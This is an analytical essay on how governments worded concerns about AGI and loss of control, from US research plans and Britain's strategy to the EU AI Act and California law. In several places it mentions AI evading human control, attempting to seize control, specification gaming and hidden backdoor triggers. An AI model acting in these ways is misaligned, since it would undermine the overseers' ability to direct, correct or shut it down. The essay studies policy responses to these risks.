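Suppose, for illustration, that one government in five is seriously worried about the risk. If 90 per cent of worried governments and 45 per cent of unworried ones would write that they take the risk seriously, a government that writes this has about a 33 per cent chance of being worried. If 60 per cent of worried governments and 3 per cent of unworried ones would pay for a team to study the risk, a government that pays for one has about an 83 per cent chance of being worried.

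Politicians sometimes put effort into official wording. Members of the European Parliament tabled five amendments to a single recital, which they would hardly have done if its wording didn't matter to them. California's legislators, by contrast, lost nothing by endorsing the Asilomar principles. Spending can also be a misleading sign of concern. A defence ministry may fund AI safety because it wants reliable drones, and an intelligence agency can study loss of control without publishing a budget.

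### Five tests

Outsiders cannot observe an attitude, but they can check whether a government wrote something that others could hold it to. Five questions help:

1. Does the body assert the risk itself, or report what other people fear?
2. Does it say when the risk might arise?
3. Where does the passage stand in the document?
4. Does the body attach an action and name someone to carry it out?
5. Could anyone tell when the condition was met, whether that means the arrival of general AI, the presence of human control or the completion of promised work?

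| Document | Asserts the risk? | Gives a time? | Place of the passage | Action with an owner? | Checkable condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Partly: it reports others' fears but accepts that they deserve "some attention" | Yes: general AI is "at least decades" away | About a page of the main text | Yes: a subcommittee watches for milestones | Partly: researchers suggested milestones, but no response follows from them |
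| US research plan, 2016 | Partly: self-improvement "may eventually" come, with no harm described | No | Last of five topics in the safety chapter | Partly: research for federal agencies, with no lead agency or budget | Partly: a proof is checkable, but not whether the research is sufficient |
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | No: AI "could surpass" people, with no danger stated | Only "long-term" | A recital; human control is in paragraph 3 | No: nobody has to guarantee control | No |
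| Japan's guidelines, 2017 | No danger to humanity stated | No, but the principle applies to present systems | One of nine principles | Partly: developers, voluntarily | Not in the principle; yes for measures in the comments |
| German strategy, 2018 | No: it leaves strong AI out | No | The definition of AI | No | Partly: it defines strong AI by ability but gives no test |
| UK strategy, 2021 | Yes | Only "long term" | Pages 17 and 60 of 65 | Yes for action 9; action 10 has no named lead | No: it does not define AGI |

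No document passes all five tests. The British government stated the danger most directly, but it left "AGI" undefined, so nobody could say when AGI had arrived. The White House told policymakers to give fears of superintelligence little weight, yet it made a forecast and gave a subcommittee something to watch for. Britain sounded far more worried, but the two governments were close on whether a named body had a job to do.

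Japan's experts did the reverse of the British, describing no threat to humanity but listing measures that an inspector could check.

The questions about actions and conditions deserve the most weight, because a body can satisfy the others with a single well-placed sentence. The place of a passage matters mainly when it changes the legal effect, as it does for a recital, since ministers are as answerable for page 60 of a strategy as for page 1. Passing a test doesn't make a government right. The White House's forecast, for example, counts as giving a time even though it now looks badly wrong.

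### "Value alignment" in the later American plans

The American research plan is the best test of whether a phrase led to anything, because officials revised it twice. Before the first revision, they asked the public for comments and received nearly 50 responses, none of which called for dropping any of the plan's strategies. The National Science and Technology Council's June 2019 update kept the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" and the two sentences under it.

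In the safety chapter, the council also wanted safe methods for the creation, evaluation, deployment and "containment" of AI, and wrote that these methods must "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". That comes close to asking for stronger evidence of control as systems become more capable, which the 2016 plan had not done.

The 2019 update also lists what agencies had started under the safety strategy since 2016. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and the Defense Department had committed itself to leading in "military ethics and AI safety". The three research programmes on the list were all about security, and the council described their common aim as combating "a range of attacks on AI systems". IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, announced SAILS and TrojAI in December 2018, and DARPA, its military counterpart, announced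 GARD in February 2019.

Research on attacks, such as TrojAI's search for hidden triggers planted in a model, deals with deliberate tampering. Value alignment concerns a system that pursues the wrong goal although nobody has tampered with it. None of the listed programmes was labelled value alignment, and none clearly belonged under that heading. Agencies may have funded relevant work elsewhere, since the list covered only selected programmes, but the plan could not have required them to. Michael Kratsios, who signed its covering letter, wrote that it did not "define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments".

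Officials sought comments for the second revision in early 2022. In its *RFI Response* (2022), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, quoted the original plan's statement that value alignment was an open research area and asked, "to whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" It pointed out that a system built to serve one person needs a fundamentally different design from one built to serve society. The British government had left the same question open the year before.

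The Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* appeared in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its safety chapter no longer has a "value-alignment" heading, only "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". The closest wording in the chapter is a request for "appropriate metrics for goal alignment". Officials replaced the old paragraph with warnings about more distant dangers, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". They also warned of "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical requirements without doing the task people wanted, as the lift did when it stopped serving the top floor.

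This was much plainer about the danger, but the chapter no longer contained the four remedies from 2016: confinement, value learning, self-monitoring and values that resist self-modification. It said only that the long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed "additional research". Officials had now explained why the research mattered, which the first plan had not done, but they gave a programme manager little idea what to fund.

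In October 2023 the National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, in partnership with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. That is about 1 per cent of what the government was spending a year on unclassified AI research when it wrote the first plan. The announcement also came after the release of ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence that a heading from 2016 led to the funding.

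### Britain before ChatGPT

The British government published three relevant documents in 2022, soon after it made promises about long-term risk and before chatbots had made AI a political issue. They show how seriously it took those promises when there was no public pressure to keep them.

The Ministry of Defence acted first, publishing its Defence AI Strategy in June. It promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" however it used AI in strategic systems. *Future Proof* had recommended something similar a year earlier, but the national strategy had left it out. The promise does better on the five tests than the sentence about AGI, because it is clear who is responsible for it and which weapons it covers. But it does not depend on AGI, so a minister could make it while believing that machines would never match people.

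In July the government published an AI action plan, which reported on progress under the strategy, and on the same day a paper on its approach to regulation. In the second paper it asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". Ten months earlier the government had said it took seriously the risk of non-aligned AGI, which was entirely hypothetical at the time. A regulator who followed the July paper would have set that risk aside.

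The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because regulators deal with products on the market, and the government had given the long-term questions to the Office for AI and the security services. But pairing "hypothetical" with "low" suggests that the drafters were not thinking of AGI, since a hypothetical risk can still be very large.

The government does not seem to have published an assessment of long-term AI risk in this period, though action 9 had not strictly promised to publish one. One of the action's two examples, the value of research infrastructure, did receive some attention. An independent review of the country's computing needs began in 2022 and reported in March 2023. Officials may have done more in private, particularly under action 10, which involved security and defence bodies, but little of what the government did publicly in the year after the declaration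 can be attributed to it.

Judged by money and staff, Britain began to take the risk seriously only in 2023. In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with technical staff who tested those models.

The earlier wording, including Britain's 2021 sentence on non-aligned AGI, can at most have given officials who were already concerned a position to cite when ministers suddenly wanted one. Britain, the United States and Japan, which had written about general AI, non-aligned AGI or controllability, were among the first to create AI safety institutes. The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain, and Japan followed in February 2024. Germany, which had excluded strong AI, was not among the ten founding members of the international network of institutes in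 November 2024, except through the EU. However, the comparison involves only a handful of countries, and ChatGPT had reached all of them. Britain, the United States and Japan also had other reasons to act early, including large research sectors.

### Counting words across many countries

Several studies have tried to measure official concern across larger collections than these six documents. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official AI documents from eleven countries, the EU and several international organisations, and report that none of the documents uses the term AGI. They suggest that lawmakers either consider existing laws adequate or think special laws will be needed only once AGI exists.

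The finding by Koundouri and colleagues depends on which documents they chose. The British strategy of 2021 and the American research plan of 2023 both name artificial general intelligence (AGI), and both countries are in the sample. But for Britain, they discuss a 2025 plan for economic opportunities and a bill in the House of Lords. They also acknowledge that AGI has no consistent operational definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy addresses it. A third explanation for the missing term is that lawmakers wrote about the same systems under other names.

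Of Australia and China, the country whose documents used the word "risk" more often imposed fewer duties, though the paper does not draw this conclusion from its word counts. "Risk" makes up 0.885 per cent of the words in the Australian documents and 0.046 per cent in the Chinese ones, a ratio of about 19 to 1. According to the paper, Australia relied on a voluntary framework, while China required providers of generative AI to register and imposed severe controls on content.

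A larger project classifies documents by meaning instead of counting words, using AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model to classify more than 950. In a later set of about 1,000 documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the best-covered risks included security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least-covered risks included AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the centralisation of power.

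Neither list includes AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, so official attention to that danger presumably falls somewhere in between. The sample is also skewed, since most of the documents are American and many are only proposals. The model tended to count documents as covering a risk when they only used governance language. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a March 2026 snapshot, describes a systematic validation study as still in progress.

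Concern about advanced AI is harder to find outside the richer countries. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African national strategies, found uneven attention to safety and a focus on near-term risks. Nigeria tied AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda presented itself as a continental hub. The study attributes this emphasis to a "catch-up imperative". A government in that position could believe superintelligence is dangerous and still leave it out of its strategy, since it has no laboratory that could build it.

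### The words that lasted

"Loss of control" has been the most successful term. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The first phrase combines both halves of Wiener's warning without mentioning AGI or superintelligence.

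The EU then copied the phrase into recital 110 of its AI Act of 2024. A recital imposes no duty, but the Act's articles require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, links the phrase to this duty by listing loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

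The code is voluntary, although companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It still does far better on the five tests than the 2017 resolution, in which members of the European Parliament wanted human control "at all times" but made nobody responsible for it. The developer now has to do the work. The law also includes a condition that outsiders can check, presuming that a model is in the most capable class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is a weak indicator of danger, but using it means that nobody has to decide whether the model is intelligent.

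California also moved from endorsing a principle to imposing a duty. In 2018 its legislature endorsed planning for existential risks but did not assign the task to anyone. A law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. These incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. That condition is easy to check but sets a high bar, because a model could escape its operators' control completely and still not count under that clause until somebody was hurt.

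Experts have tried to define "loss of control" more exactly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that an irreversible loss of control over some systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". According to that report, a system would need the capability to undermine control and would also have to use it, either because somebody designed it to or because of a technical fault.

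Both reports call the scenarios hypothetical and record wide disagreement about how likely they are. The full report adds that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation". Delvaux made the same point in 2016 with the words "if not prepared for", but her committee removed them. Governments nominated experts to advise on the report, but scientists wrote it, so no government is committed to its conclusions.

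The idea has also become more explicit in China. The AI safety framework that a national standards committee issued in September 2024 includes the possibility of AI "attempting to seize control from humans". No earlier Chinese use of *kekong* is as clear about which kind of control is meant.

"AGI" came back into government use more slowly and with a less settled meaning. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a collection of statements by officials and experts, quotes a bipartisan group of four US senators who found no "widespread agreement on the definition of AGI". They still asked Senate committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and prepare a policy. At the end of 2025, Congress ordered the Defense Department to set up a steering committee by April 2026 on the future of AI, including AGI. Seven years earlier, Congress had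 left the term out of the definition of AI it enacted for the same department.

European leaders mostly used "AGI" for something they hoped to have. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, telling a budget conference that officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning "around 2050" and now expected it "already next year". The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan likewise anticipated a leap towards AGI "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks". These statements are the Commission's own and give a time, but they present AGI as a reason to invest. The British government was naming a danger when it used the word in 2021, but an official who uses it in 2025 may not be.

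The word "superintelligence" has appeared in bills more often than in laws. In September 2025 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that defines both "artificial superintelligence" and a "loss-of-control scenario" and would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing. That month the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum in the US Capitol on the global risks of AGI, described in the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Like Bostrom's briefing at the UN ten years earlier, the forum presented the subject to officials but did not commit any of them to addressing it.

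"Strong AI" and "the singularity" seem to have almost disappeared from new official texts. "Safety" has also become less prominent. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced "Safety" in its institute's name with "Standards and Innovation". The new names shifted the emphasis towards misuse and competition, although both bodies kept testing advanced models.

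### Is "AGI" too vague for policy?

As "AGI" spread through official speech, a dispute broke out over whether governments should use the term. Even some people who think advanced AI is extremely dangerous objected to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it "not very useful" in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for treating AI as a matter of national security. They argue that machines do not acquire abilities in the order humans do. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI might automate much of the economy before it learns to fold clothes, so there will be no clear moment when AGI arrives.

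Under the White House's all-or-nothing definition of 2016, a system that could design a dangerous virus but failed at some trivial task would not be general AI. A rule that takes effect at AGI could therefore come far too late. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead base policy on three specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research.

They make an exception for "superintelligence", which they define as AI vastly more capable than humans at "virtually all tasks". Their objection seems to apply to this word too. A system that could not fold clothes might also fail the test for superintelligence, and Negele and colleagues found its definitions "even sparser and less concrete" than those of AGI. Because superintelligence is a more extreme case, people are less likely to disagree about whether a system qualifies once it exists, but by then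 a definition would be of little use to a regulator.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object for a different reason. They say researchers build up "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. They were writing about research goals, but governments can do the same. A ministry that promises to prepare for AGI can postpone deciding which abilities worry it, who should test for them and what it would do about a bad result, all of which the British strategy left open.

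Other critics object to the idea itself, not only to its vagueness. Mueller, in *The Myth of AGI*, traces the most alarming scenarios to three connected fallacies and argues that the illusion distorts the governance of digital technology. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls such fears "wishful worries", imagined threats that draw attention and resources away from urgent problems and help a few companies to consolidate control. If these fears had crowded out other problems in official texts, privacy and transparency should have received less coverage, but they are among the best-covered subjects in the AGORA collection. That collection is too American to settle the matter, and it doesn't measure ministers' time or press attention, which may be more likely to be diverted.

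Negele and colleagues accept much of the criticism of the term AGI but still use it because, they argue, it is so firmly part of public discussion that policymakers need to know what people mean by it. They sort the definitions by four milestones: AI that matches people at AI research, at science in general, at all cognitive work, and at all work, including physical work. These could arrive in that order, years apart. A government worried about runaway self-improvement has to be ready for the first, while a government worried mainly about mass unemployment might have until the third. Both governments could use the term to discuss their worries together, but they would need to choose a milestone before they could agree on a deadline.

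Governments can work with a contested word if their binding rules use narrower ones, as environmental and privacy laws do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite the argument that disagreement about privacy has helped the concept adapt as technology and society change. Courts apply a narrower term, "personal data", to particular files.

It also makes sense to use the term AGI when commissioning studies and more precise wording when writing rules. The four senators admitted that nobody could define the term, but used it to give committees a task. Instead of listing immediate measures, Negele and colleagues want the Commission's president to order a report on preparing for AGI. Committees and people writing reports can start by choosing a definition, but an inspector deciding whether a company has broken a rule cannot. The inspector needs wording closer to the European code's, which describes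 what people must still be able to do to a model.
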